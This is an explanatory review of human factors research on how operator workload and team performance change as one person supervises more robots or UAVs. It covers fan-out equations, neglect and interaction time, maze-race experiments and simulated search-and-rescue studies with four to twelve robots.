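# How operator performance degrades as the number of controlled robots or UAVs rises

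## What changes when one operator is given more vehicles

One person can direct several robots or uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) at once, provided the vehicles do part of the work themselves. As the number of vehicles per person grows, the team's total output usually rises, then flattens, and in some experiments falls. Each vehicle tends to contribute less, and the operator works harder. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ran most of the controlled experiments on this between 2002 and 2012, largely with simulated vehicles.

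Interest in giving one operator more vehicles comes mostly from the cost and scarcity of trained people. Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues pointed out in *Provocation* (2007) that a single UAV still needed a whole team to launch, control, recover and maintain it. Designers at the time hoped for four vehicles per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds one day. Hancock and colleagues preferred one vehicle per person and expected higher ratios to lead to overload and confusion.

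The number of vehicles assigned to one operator, in practice or in proposals, still varies widely in 2026. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian military unit, assigns five bomber drones to one pilot to save manpower. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation by NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk in which one ground supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft. Proposals for the drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighter jets have ranged from three to eight per crewed aircraft. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) could not establish how many the service now expects one person to manage.

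Such figures are hard to compare because "control" can mean very different jobs. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found different limits for two jobs when they tested experienced military operators in the same simulated control room. One operator could look after about 15 aircraft when the job was only to watch their health readings (engine, communications and so on). When operators had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline through the aircraft's cameras, three aircraft were too many for most of them, and seven of the ten gave up before the scenarios ended. In a later surveillance task with extra software aids, the limit was still three.

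The display also affected how many aircraft an operator could handle. With a paper checklist and only one aircraft's readings on the screen at a time, operators found five aircraft exhausting and took five minutes to check each one. When the researchers showed all the aircraft together and marked abnormal values, each check took two minutes, and the same operators handled ten aircraft as well as they had handled five. Only five people took part in this monitoring study, so the limit of 15 is approximate, but a fivefold gap between two jobs is hard to attribute to the small sample.

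In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared earlier studies in which the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively ranged from one to twelve. They doubted that these numbers could be meaningfully compared without knowing what each study counted as control and how much automation helped the operator. They also noted that "effectively" generally meant that an expert had judged the performance acceptable. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls it impractical to define one manageable size for robot swarms. The question of how many vehicles one person can control therefore can't be answered without specifying the task and the vehicle, and it helps to know the display and the standard of acceptable performance as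 well.

### Supervisory control and its loops

Nearly all of this work concerns supervisory control, in which a person monitors automated vehicles and gives them intermittent instructions instead of steering them continuously. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes the supervisor's job as a repeating cycle of planning what the automation should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome for the next plan.

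Cummings and colleagues divide the control of a UAV into three nested loops. The innermost loop, guidance and motion control, makes constant small corrections to keep the aircraft in stable flight. The navigation loop around it takes the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management. If the UAV is surveying a flooded valley, for example, someone must decide where to point the camera, whether the shape on a roof is a person, and whether to break off the survey and circle. A check on the aircraft's health (fuel, engine temperature, radio link) runs alongside all three loops, and busy operators tend to neglect it.

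If an inner loop fails, the outer loops fail too. For example, a stalled aircraft cannot carry out a photographic survey. An operator who flies by hand must therefore put flying first, which leaves little attention for the survey. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military UAV with a crew of two, to crews not putting flying first.

An operator who is given a second UAV must work each manual control loop twice, once for each aircraft. Flying two aircraft by hand is close to impossible for one person, but ten that fly and navigate by themselves leave the operator only the mission decisions, which come up less often and can sometimes wait. In every study that Cummings and colleagues compared, the researchers had automated the innermost loop, usually without mentioning it, so the results do not show how many aircraft a person could fly by hand.

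### Measuring the result

Total performance is what the operator and all the vehicles achieve together, such as victims found or targets hit. Performance per robot is that total divided by team size, the number of vehicles one operator controls. The gain from one more robot is the change in the total when one is added, which can be negative.

To see how the three differ, suppose an operator searches a building with 4 robots, then 8, then 12, for the same length of time each time.

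| Robots | Targets found | Targets per robot | Average gain per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | – |
| 8 | 12 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

A rescue chief who already owns a dozen robots cares about the total, and will call the step from four to eight a success. An accountant who pays for each robot will call the same step a decline, because eight robots now find only what six would have found at the original rate. Both have read the data correctly. For deciding whether to buy more, the last column is the useful one: robots five to eight are worth having if a target is worth more than a robot, and robots nine to twelve are not worth having even for free. (The total is highest at eight among the sizes tested. The true peak could lie at seven or ten.)

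In a NASA simulation reported in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had fifteen military UAV pilots fly one, three and five simulated aircraft for 40 minutes each. Software kept the aircraft flying, but the pilots set every route and circling pattern. They completed on average 2.94, 9.31 and 12.69 surveillance missions, or 2.94, 3.10 and 2.54 per aircraft. Output per aircraft held up at three and dropped at five, while the total kept rising. The second and third aircraft added about 3.2 missions each, and the fourth and fifth added about 1.7 each. Only 18 missions were available, which may have lowered the five-aircraft figure slightly.

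Most of the loss seems to have come from idle circling. After finishing a mission, an aircraft circled until the pilot sent it elsewhere. This wait averaged 16 seconds with one aircraft, 76 with three and 214 with five. Multiplying the five-aircraft average by the number of missions gives roughly 45 of the 200 available aircraft-minutes spent circling.

Errors should be counted separately, because one bad error can outweigh many completed missions. The NASA pilots also had to keep their aircraft a safe distance from other traffic. When controlling one aircraft, they did so in all 86 conflicts. They failed in one of 90 conflicts with three aircraft and two of 89 with five. Failures rose with the number of aircraft, as expected, but three failures are too few to establish a trend.

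The remaining measures concern the operator. Workload is how demanding the work is, and researchers mostly measure it by asking operators, usually with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate the task they have just done. Wisk and NASA used it in their three-aircraft test, along with a second rating scale and measurements of response times and delays. People can often maintain their performance by trying harder, so workload may rise well before performance drops.

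Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator might see on the map where six UAVs are and still not realise that two of them lack the fuel to get home. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which situation awareness fell as the number of UAVs rose from one to two to four. It fell at all three levels of automation tested, and most steeply when the operators worked manually.

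Utilization is the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. Unlike a questionnaire score, researchers can calculate it from a log of the operator's actions. It leaves out some of the effort, though, because keeping eight vehicles' plans in mind between tasks is tiring but may not appear in the log.

### The shape of the curve

As an operator is given more vehicles, total performance can rise steadily, level off, or peak and then fall. One would expect a steady rise while the operator has time to spare, because each new vehicle gets the attention it needs. The NASA totals were still rising at five aircraft, though the gains had already begun to shrink.

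Performance plateaus once the operator has no time left and additional vehicles just wait. It can also plateau because the task has run out of targets. Only the first kind of plateau is a human limit, and to tell which kind it is, one must know whether there was still work left to do.

Total performance can fall when an operator is given more vehicles. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) reports that with simulated search robots, the total rose from four robots to eight and fell at twelve. A fall is harder to explain than a plateau, because an operator with too many vehicles could in principle ignore the surplus and do no worse than before. When Porat and colleagues gave single operators four video feeds, some did look at only three or fewer. For the total to fall, the extra vehicles must make the others less effective. They might force the operator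 to switch constantly, and people respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after a switch. They might also hide an urgent problem among trivial ones, or get in one another's way.

### Vehicles, events and autonomy

Three variables affect these curves, and studies often change more than one at a time. Team size is the number of vehicles. The event arrival rate is how often events need the operator's attention, counted per vehicle or for the whole team. The level of autonomy is how much of the moving, navigating and deciding a vehicle or its software does without the operator.

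Adding vehicles normally adds events. If each of N vehicles needs attention λ times an hour, and each occasion takes the operator s hours, then the vehicles produce N × λ events an hour and keep the operator busy for a share N × λ × s of the time, as long as that share is below one. Suppose each vehicle needs a minute of attention six times an hour. Four vehicles would keep the operator busy 40% of the time, and eight would do so 80% of the time. Twelve would need 72 minutes of work every hour, so a backlog would build up. Queueing models describe this backlog.

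Some events come from the surroundings rather than the vehicles. For example, a collapsed building holds the same number of victims however many robots search it. But more robots cover more ground per minute, so the operator has more camera images to check in the same time.

If an operator does worse with twelve of these vehicles than with four, the cause could be the number of vehicles or the number of events, since both have tripled. Twelve vehicles may be too many to watch and remember, or the operator may be able to watch twelve but not handle 72 interruptions an hour. An experiment that changes only the team size cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction affects the remedy, because if the events cause the decline, making the vehicles need help less often would restore performance without reducing their number.

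To separate the effect of the number of vehicles from the effect of interruptions, an experimenter has to vary them independently. Twelve vehicles that each need attention twice an hour produce 24 interruptions an hour, the same as four vehicles that each need it six times. If the operator performs equally well with both teams, the interruptions caused the decline seen when vehicles were added. If the operator still performs worse with twelve, the number of vehicles caused some of that decline.

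In the NASA simulation, Monk and colleagues scripted six traffic conflicts into every run, regardless of the number of aircraft, while the mission work grew with that number. Pilots reacted to single conflicts about as fast with five aircraft as with one, but idle circling after each mission increased thirteenfold. This difference may be due as much to the alarms as to the number of events, because every conflict set off an audible alarm, whereas pilots had to remember to check whether a mission had ended. The results therefore don't establish that the extra work, rather than the extra aircraft, caused the increase in circling.

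In the same runs, the pilot took about 15 seconds to steer away an aircraft they were not currently working with if it was the only one in conflict, and about 30 seconds if another aircraft was in conflict at the same moment. Simultaneous conflicts occurred only in the runs with three or five aircraft, and they account for most of the apparent slowing in the raw averages for larger teams.

Autonomy makes the effect of adding vehicles harder to isolate, partly because it changes how many events the operator must handle. If software resolves half of each vehicle's problems, eight vehicles produce only as many events as four did without it. The software may lengthen the time a vehicle can safely go unattended, which is the starting point for estimating fan-out, the number of similar vehicles one person can handle. Better software can also make each vehicle more productive and leave the operator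 less aware of what the vehicles are doing. If one team flies eight UAVs with good route-planning software and another flies four without it, a difference in their results could come from the software, the number of aircraft or the number of interruptions.

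## Fan-out: how long a robot can be ignored and how long it takes to instruct

After instructing a robot, an operator can leave it and attend to others. Researchers estimate fan-out, the number of similar robots one person can handle, from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then work with the robot to bring it to peak performance.

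### Serving robots in turn

Suppose an operator looks after identical robots in rotation. Each one runs acceptably on its own for 300 seconds and takes 30 seconds to instruct. After instructing the first robot, the operator has 300 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough for 300 / 30 = 10 others. Counting the first robot as well gives

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 300 / 30 + 1 = 11.

With twelve robots, each robot would wait 330 seconds while the operator instructed the other eleven, and would spend the last 30 seconds of that wait below the acceptable level.

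Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived the equation in this way and treated the result as an upper bound. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had reached the same result from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, IT / (IT + NT). Here that share is 30 / 330, or one eleventh, so eleven robots take up all of it. An operator working at full fan-out is therefore busy 100% of the time, with nothing in reserve if two robots need help at once. (Later versions of the equation add the time that robots spend waiting for help.)

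The equation holds only for independent robots. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent if none can do another's job and no robot's performance affects another's. The robots need not be identical. An operator can handle a mixed team if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. A robot that needs attention after 60 seconds can share an operator with at most two robots that each take 30 seconds of the operator's time, however long those two can run unattended.

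Neglect time also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. If a higher standard means the operator can leave each robot for only 90 seconds instead of 300, fan-out drops from 11 to 4 with the same robots and operator. A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but doesn't speed up the search. Greater autonomy is a more useful way to lengthen neglect time, provided the robot doesn't become much harder to instruct.

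### Activity time instead of neglect time

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that operators often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got there. Operators also distrusted the robots' ability to get around obstacles, so they set nearby goals that they thought the robots could reach. Olsen and Wood also lacked a good measure of how long a robot kept moving while the operator was still attending to it.

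They therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is

fan-out = AT / IT.

Activity time is easy to log, and it already reflects the operator's caution. However, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and that the error grows as operators judge the robots' abilities less accurately.

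Olsen and Wood's equation, AT / IT, has no "+ 1" because it gives the average number of robots at work, while NT / IT + 1 gives the number the operator looks after. They relate AT to NT by AT = NT + O × IT, where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is 1 and AT / IT equals NT / IT + 1. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and AT / IT equals NT / IT. With the 300 and 30 seconds used above, AT / IT is then 10 instead of 11. The operator still looks after eleven robots, but one of them is always standing still to receive instructions.

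### What interaction time includes

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- monitoring all the robots and selecting the one to help next
- switching context, which means recalling that robot's goal and its difficulties
- solving the problem, by working out what the robot should do
- giving the command through the mouse, keyboard or joystick.

They thought the last part was minor when someone controls several robots. They expected the first two to grow with team size, because a larger team takes longer to look over and its robots get into more varied situations.

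Even a small increase of this kind can lower the fan-out. Suppose each interaction in the earlier example takes 30 seconds, plus one second of looking for each robot in the team. With eight robots, an interaction takes 38 seconds, and the operator needs 266 seconds to serve the other seven, which fits into the 300 available. With nine, it takes 39 seconds, and serving the other eight takes 312, which is too long. The extra second per robot therefore cuts the fan-out from eleven to eight. A fan-out estimate based on interaction times measured with one or two robots is likely to be too high for a large team.

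### The maze races

Olsen and Wood tested their equation in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. The robots had to touch ten targets as quickly as possible, and most of the maze stayed dark on the screen until a robot visited it. The operator directed each robot by dragging a small square to its destination. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles. A "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal, but it never backed up, so dead ends trapped it. A "plan" robot detected every obstacle within a certain radius and found the shortest path around them.

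In the first trials, some of the paid students made little effort, and the videotapes showed that they could have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood then organised races, with eight people in a room at identical workstations and cash prizes for the first three finishers. Each competition consisted of eight races, or 64 runs. Fan-out rose and became more uniform.

To measure fan-out, the researchers gave each person 18 robots, more than they thought anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. They repeated the competition with fewer obstacles, and again with a smaller display that operators had to scroll to see the whole maze.

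| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Better navigation more than tripled fan-out in the denser maze. Clearing some of the obstacles raised fan-out most for the plan robots, by almost 80%, and by about 14% for the bounce robots. These figures are probably somewhat high for real robots because the simulated ones never crashed or broke down. Operators who worry about crashes intervene sooner.

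In a fourth competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. The last column below shows the number of moving bounce robots multiplied by their speed, a rough measure of the ground the team covered per unit of time.

| Speed setting | Fan-out, simple | Fan-out, bounce | Bounce fan-out × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
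| 12 | – | 1.82 | 21.8 |
| 15 | – | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Faster robots reached obstacles sooner, so the operator could keep fewer of them moving. At speed 9, operators couldn't keep even one simple robot moving all the time. But the fastest bounce robots together travelled about 80% further per unit of time than the slowest, although their fan-out was little more than a third as high. Some of that travel may have been over ground already searched, but choosing the robots with the highest fan-out, which were the slowest ones here, would probably still lead to a slower search.

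### When the task has no use for more robots

Sometimes an operator could handle more robots than the task needs. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, and it lowered the fan-out they measured in early trials even though the operators weren't overloaded. All the robots started in one corner of the maze, where only a few had room to search. Once the leading robots had moved on, people kept working with those and left the rest behind. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved this problem. Saturation also came early when the whole maze was visible, because sending robots to known targets is a much smaller job than searching for hidden ones.

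Even in the dark mazes, the number of moving robots rose at the start of a run and then fell as the robots found the targets. An average over the whole run includes the end, when less work remained, so it may understate how many robots the operator could have handled.

Task saturation complicates the most obvious way to find an operator's limit, which is to add robots until total performance stops rising. Olsen and Wood call the range where performance stays level the fan-out plateau. They sketched it but chose not to measure it, because that would have taken many runs at each of about eight team sizes, and realistic tasks last from 20 minutes to several hours. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that they found a plateau at about eight robots, but *Fan-out* contains no such measurement.

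In an experiment reported in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010), people searched five buildings for bombs with six simulated robots, either alone or sharing the robots with a partner. Solo operators kept 3.47 robots active on average, while those in pairs kept 2.19 active each. Bombs found per person fell from 5 to 3.56, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whetten and colleagues concluded that fan-out had fallen by more than 35% without a loss of performance. That reading is generous, since bombs per person fell by 29% and only eight people worked alone in that condition, too few to rule out a real loss. Their explanation for why two people did not find more than twice as many bombs as one is more convincing. They suspected saturation, meaning that with only five buildings, extra active robots had little to add.

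### What the races tested

Olsen and Wood could not time an interaction directly, because most of it happens in the operator's head. Instead, they divided activity time by the fan-out they had counted. They called the result "interaction effort" and used it as an index for comparing interfaces, without claiming it was an exact time.

If interaction time is calculated from the equation, the equation will always appear to fit. The calculated figure is just the average time between commands. Suppose an operator gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds. That makes 3,000 seconds of robot movement, or an average of five robots moving at once. Dividing the activity time of 15 seconds by the fan-out of 5 gives an interaction time of 3 seconds, which is also 600 / 200. The result would be the same if the operator had been idle for half of each interval.

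The test is whether interaction effort stays constant when the robots change but the controls do not. If it does, researchers can measure it with one type of robot and use it to predict fan-out with another.

| Robot type | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.06 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.77 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
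| Plan | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

With the large display, the differences between robot types were not statistically significant at either obstacle density. This supports the equation fairly well, given that activity time more than tripled between the simple and plan robots at 35% density. It doesn't prove constancy, because each competition had only eight participants and the figures at 22% density still differ by up to a quarter.

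The smaller display raised interaction effort for every robot type, as expected of a worse interface. The increase was largest for the simple robots, which now differed significantly from the other two types. Olsen and Wood noticed that people with a fan-out barely above one spent nearly all their time entering commands for a single robot and did little planning. The equation did not capture this change in the kind of work people were doing.

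In the speed test, as the bounce robots' speed rose from 3 to 15, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood took this as a sign that monitoring and context switching shrink when fewer robots are active, as they had expected. (People may also have worked faster when their robots stopped more often.) But if their explanation is right, the plan robots in the first competition should have needed more effort per command than the bounce robots, because their fan-out was higher, and they needed about the same. Robots that find their own way save the operator some problem solving, which may have offset the extra monitoring. In that case the constant total effort is partly a coincidence, and there is no reason to expect it with 15 active robots.

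Counting active robots also doesn't show whether they are useful. Two robots searching the same corridor both count as active, as does a robot moving towards an area that another has just searched. The goal is total performance, which Olsen and Wood defined as the time taken to touch all the targets, but they did not report how it varied with the number of robots.

### Predicting a team's performance from one robot

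Crandall and colleagues instead measured how well a robot performed while its operator was busy with something else. Their main experiment, published in 2005, had 40 students with no experience of the robots guide them through mazes in simulation. A student could work with a robot for as long as they liked. When they clicked a button to say they were done, the software locked them out of that robot for a random time of up to a minute. Meanwhile they had to guide a second robot or, if that one was locked too, do two-digit sums.

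Throughout, the researchers scored each robot by how fast it was approaching its goal, as a fraction of the fastest approach possible. Averaging the scores gave one curve for how performance decays after the operator leaves and another for how it recovers after the operator returns. Choosing a minimum acceptable score fixes both the neglect time and the interaction time. Performance keeps falling briefly after the operator returns, because they first have to work out what the robot has been doing. Both curves depend on the maze, which the researchers rated for complexity by its number of junctions and amount of clutter. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003), an earlier account of the method, shows two mazes with complexity scores of 0.37 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

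In mazes of similar complexity (0.35), a robot following a series of waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds alone. By then, robots that took one instruction per junction or were steered by joystick had fallen to zero or close to it. An operator had to attend to the joystick robot almost constantly to keep it at an average of 30%. Eight experienced people repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but it no longer performed better overall because errors in its estimate of its position sometimes put the waypoints in the wrong place.

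The researchers then tried to predict how well one person would control three robots. They first measured the curves of 13 people using two kinds of control, the junction-by-junction kind and one in which the software explored a region the operator chose. For each of the four possible ways to divide three robots between the two kinds, they looked for the neglect and interaction times that gave the highest total performance while leaving the operator enough time for every robot. Another 24 people then ran the teams, each of which had to collect nine goals.

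The predicted completion times were close to the real ones in the simplest mazes, but in more complex mazes, teams with two or three junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators, who were very busy, stationed the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. They could safely ignore a robot that had no goal nearby, because any robot could collect any goal. This broke the assumption of independence and, in this case, helped the operators.

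The method did rank the four mixtures in almost the right order, so a designer could have used it to choose between them. This is better evidence than the maze races, because one group's measurements predicted another group's results. However, every team had three robots, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for ten, where monitoring and switching should take up more of the operator's time.

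### A sharp limit or a gradual decline

A fan-out of 11 depends on the threshold chosen for acceptable performance and does not mark a point where performance suddenly drops. Suppose that the robots that need 30 seconds of instruction decline steadily from 100% performance to zero over 600 seconds when unattended. If 50% is acceptable, neglect time is 300 seconds and fan-out is 11. The table shows what happens if the operator serves these robots in strict rotation and a robot does nothing useful while it receives instructions.

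| Robots | Performance when the operator returns | Average performance per robot | Total, in fully productive robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 73% | 4.4 |
| 11 | 50% | 68% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 25% | 59% | 9.4 |
| 21 | 0% | 48% | 10.0 |

Performance per robot declines gradually beyond six robots, with no sharp change at 11. The eleventh robot adds 0.53 to the total and the twelfth adds 0.48. The total levels off only at 21, when robots begin to stand idle. A gradual decline is also closer to what experiments show. Velagapudi and colleagues found that performance per robot fell as their teams grew. Their total also dropped at twelve robots, which this simple model cannot account for because it assumes surplus robots do no harm.

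Aiming for full fan-out may even be a mistake. Whetten and colleagues simulated an operator with a theoretical fan-out of ten, and total performance was highest when the operator used only half of this capacity, because the operator could then return to each robot before that robot's performance had dropped far. The size of that benefit depends heavily on their assumptions. At full capacity, the simulated operator left each robot after bringing it to only a tenth of its possible performance, so extra attention was bound to improve performance. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that real operators rarely wait for a threshold before they act.

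Researchers still use the equation to choose team sizes. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied it to simulated drones that inspect buildings mostly by themselves while a pilot supervises through a mixed-reality headset. From early trials they estimated that each drone would need the pilot every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They then had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each.

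With five, ten and fifteen drones, each drone inspected an average of 39.6, 38.2 and 32.1 points, or about 198, 382 and 482 in total. At least part of the drop at fifteen occurred because the drones were running out of points to inspect, so it is not clear confirmation of the predicted limit. The buildings had only 532 points, which meant fifteen drones could average at most 35.5 each. The researchers also paused the simulation to test the pilots' awareness of the drones' status. Scores fell from 0.86 to 0.63 (out of 1) between five and ten drones, then barely changed. GPS failures increased in proportion to the number of drones, so the pilots also had more faults to track. Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 drones as an upper bound and five to ten as the more practical range.

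Based on the estimates that produced the figure of 10.6, fifteen drones would have required about 140% of a pilot's time. Pilots coped by doing less for each drone. One said that with a small fleet he could reroute drones to finish the smaller buildings first, but with a large fleet he concentrated on keeping them all safe. Rerouting took longer than any other interaction in the estimate, about 51 seconds each time, and was also the easiest to skip. Fan-out treats the time each robot needs as fixed, but operators can reduce that time by accepting a less efficient search. This trade-off is hard to detect from fan-out alone, and *Developing performance metrics for the supervisory control of multiple robots* proposes using several kinds of measures for human-robot teams.

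## Search experiments with four, eight and twelve ground robots

In a series of experiments published from 2008 onwards, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University measured how many victims operators found with teams of four, eight and twelve simulated rescue robots, rather than estimating a limit from neglect and interaction times. Operators found more victims with eight robots than with four, but no more with twelve than with four.

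The experiments ran in USARSim, an urban search and rescue simulator built on a commercial game engine. It reproduces a robot's camera picture, laser scanner and movement. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara cite several tests in which simulated robots behaved much like real ones. The building, taken from a 2006 robot rescue competition, was a maze-like hall with many rooms, full of chairs, desks, cabinets and bricks. The victims were spread evenly through it.

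These robots had little autonomy. The operator placed waypoints on a map, and the robot drove to each in turn and stopped at the last. Operators could also steer a robot directly, for instance to free it when it got stuck. The screen showed a small live picture from every robot's camera. Selecting a robot brought up a larger picture and controls for turning the camera. The map filled in as the robots' laser scanners measured the walls.

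To record a victim, the operator had to notice a body in one of the pictures, select that robot, stop it, and work out from the map where it was and which way its camera pointed. Then they had to match what they saw to features on the map and place a mark. A victim counted as found if the mark was within 2 metres of the true position. In one experiment with four robots, operators found 4.5 victims on average by this standard, but only 2.7 when the mark had to be within 75 centimetres.

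### From four robots to twelve

In *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues report the average number of victims that operators found using live video. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

| Robots | Victims found | Victims per robot | Average gain per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 1.20 | – |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.88 | +0.57 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 0.39 | −0.59 |

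The area explored also peaked at eight robots, though less sharply. Workload kept rising up to twelve robots, even though a team of twelve achieved no more than a team of four.

Several papers report this peak, but they seem to describe the same runs. Velagapudi and colleagues published the rise and fall in 2008. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports it in the same words for one of three groups in a larger experiment. Lewis and Sycara explain that a later comparison of displays reused that group's data. The papers should therefore not count as independent replications, and the peak at eight probably rests on about 15 people, each of whom worked with all three team sizes.

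In the comparison of displays, the number of robots significantly affected every measure except the number of waypoints per mission. Operators apparently placed waypoints at about the same rate regardless of team size, so robots in a team of twelve got, on average, roughly a third as many each as robots in a team of four. Some robots probably got none. In a later study by Wang, Lewis and Chien, *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, pairs of operators shared 24 robots and never gave a waypoint to about four of them.

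If an operator could issue only a fixed number of waypoints, that would explain why each robot contributed less, and perhaps why the total stopped growing, but not why the total fell by a third, since the operator could have left four of the twelve robots idle and controlled the other eight.

Scoring may account for part of the fall in victims found. Operators marked victims less accurately as teams grew, so with twelve robots they may have seen some victims but placed the marks more than 2 metres away, too far to count. They may also have missed more victims altogether. Lewis and Sycara note that in earlier searches, operators who shifted their attention between robots more often tended to do better, and they suspected that victims passed in front of one camera while the operator was busy with another robot. Neither explanation explains the drop in area explored. Perhaps operators who spread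 their waypoints over twelve robots sent each one only a short way, so the robots' searches overlapped more.

### Directing the robots, watching the cameras, or both

Lee and colleagues split the operator's job in two to find out which part limited performance. They divided 45 paid participants into three groups of 15, and every participant worked with four, eight and twelve robots. Full-task operators directed the robots and searched for victims. Explorers only directed the robots and were told to cover as much ground as possible. Watchers only searched, turning the cameras and marking victims while the robots followed recorded paths.

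For each team size, the researchers chose one representative run by an explorer and replayed it to all the watchers, who could pause a robot while they marked a victim. Lewis and Sycara explain that paths from the full-task runs would have revealed where the victims were, because those robots had stopped wherever someone marked one. A computer planner would have kept the robots moving constantly, and they would probably have covered more ground than robots under human control.

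Explorers and full-task operators covered about the same area and reported similar workload. With twelve robots, watchers found twice as many victims (which would be nine or ten) as full-task operators and reported substantially lower workload. They also placed their marks more accurately.

### Whether navigation was the limit

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation limited how many robots one person could control. People who only had to look for victims found twice as many as people who also had to navigate, but people who only had to navigate covered no more ground than those doing both tasks. They recommended automating navigation and leaving people to identify victims.

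The explorers' result counts slightly against this argument. If operators had too little time for navigation, explorers should have used the time they saved on victims to cover more ground. Lewis and Sycara had expected them to cover slightly more.

Marking victims may have taken too little time to affect the area explored. In the experiment with pairs of operators, people who set waypoints by hand took about 19 seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim. At that rate, five to seven victims would take around two minutes, so an explorer would gain little by skipping them. Alternatively, something other than the operator's time, such as the robots' speed or the clutter, may have limited the area both groups explored.

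The watchers' result has a different weakness. All 15 watched the same twelve-robot run, so their score depended on how many victims the robots happened to pass in that run, while the full-task average comes from 15 different runs. The watchers also didn't have to explore the area themselves, because the run they watched came from someone who had been able to concentrate on exploring.

Later experiments with robots that planned their own routes don't have this problem, and they support the conclusion. Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, had single operators supervise twelve such robots for 15 minutes. With live video the operators found 9.03 victims on average, almost twice the full-task figure of 4.73. This is only rough support, because the two experiments did not necessarily offer the same number of victims to find. (Brooks and colleagues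 had placed 100 in a building too large for anyone to finish exploring.)

Once the robots navigated by themselves, however, operators struggled to keep up with the cameras. Lewis and colleagues report another experiment with twelve self-navigating robots, in which operators using live video found an average of 9.10 victims and missed 9.34 others that had appeared on camera. Navigation seems to have been the tighter limit when operators placed waypoints by hand. But automating it will not let one person search with any number of robots, because operators with twelve cameras already miss about half the victims that appear on them.

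### Stored panoramas instead of live video

To test whether watching live video was the main difficulty, the researchers replaced it with still panoramas. Operators still set waypoints, but when a robot reached the last one, it stopped and turned its camera to take a panorama. An icon on the map marked the spot, and the operator could open the panorama whenever they had time. The idea came from space missions, where limited bandwidth and signal delays make live control impractical.

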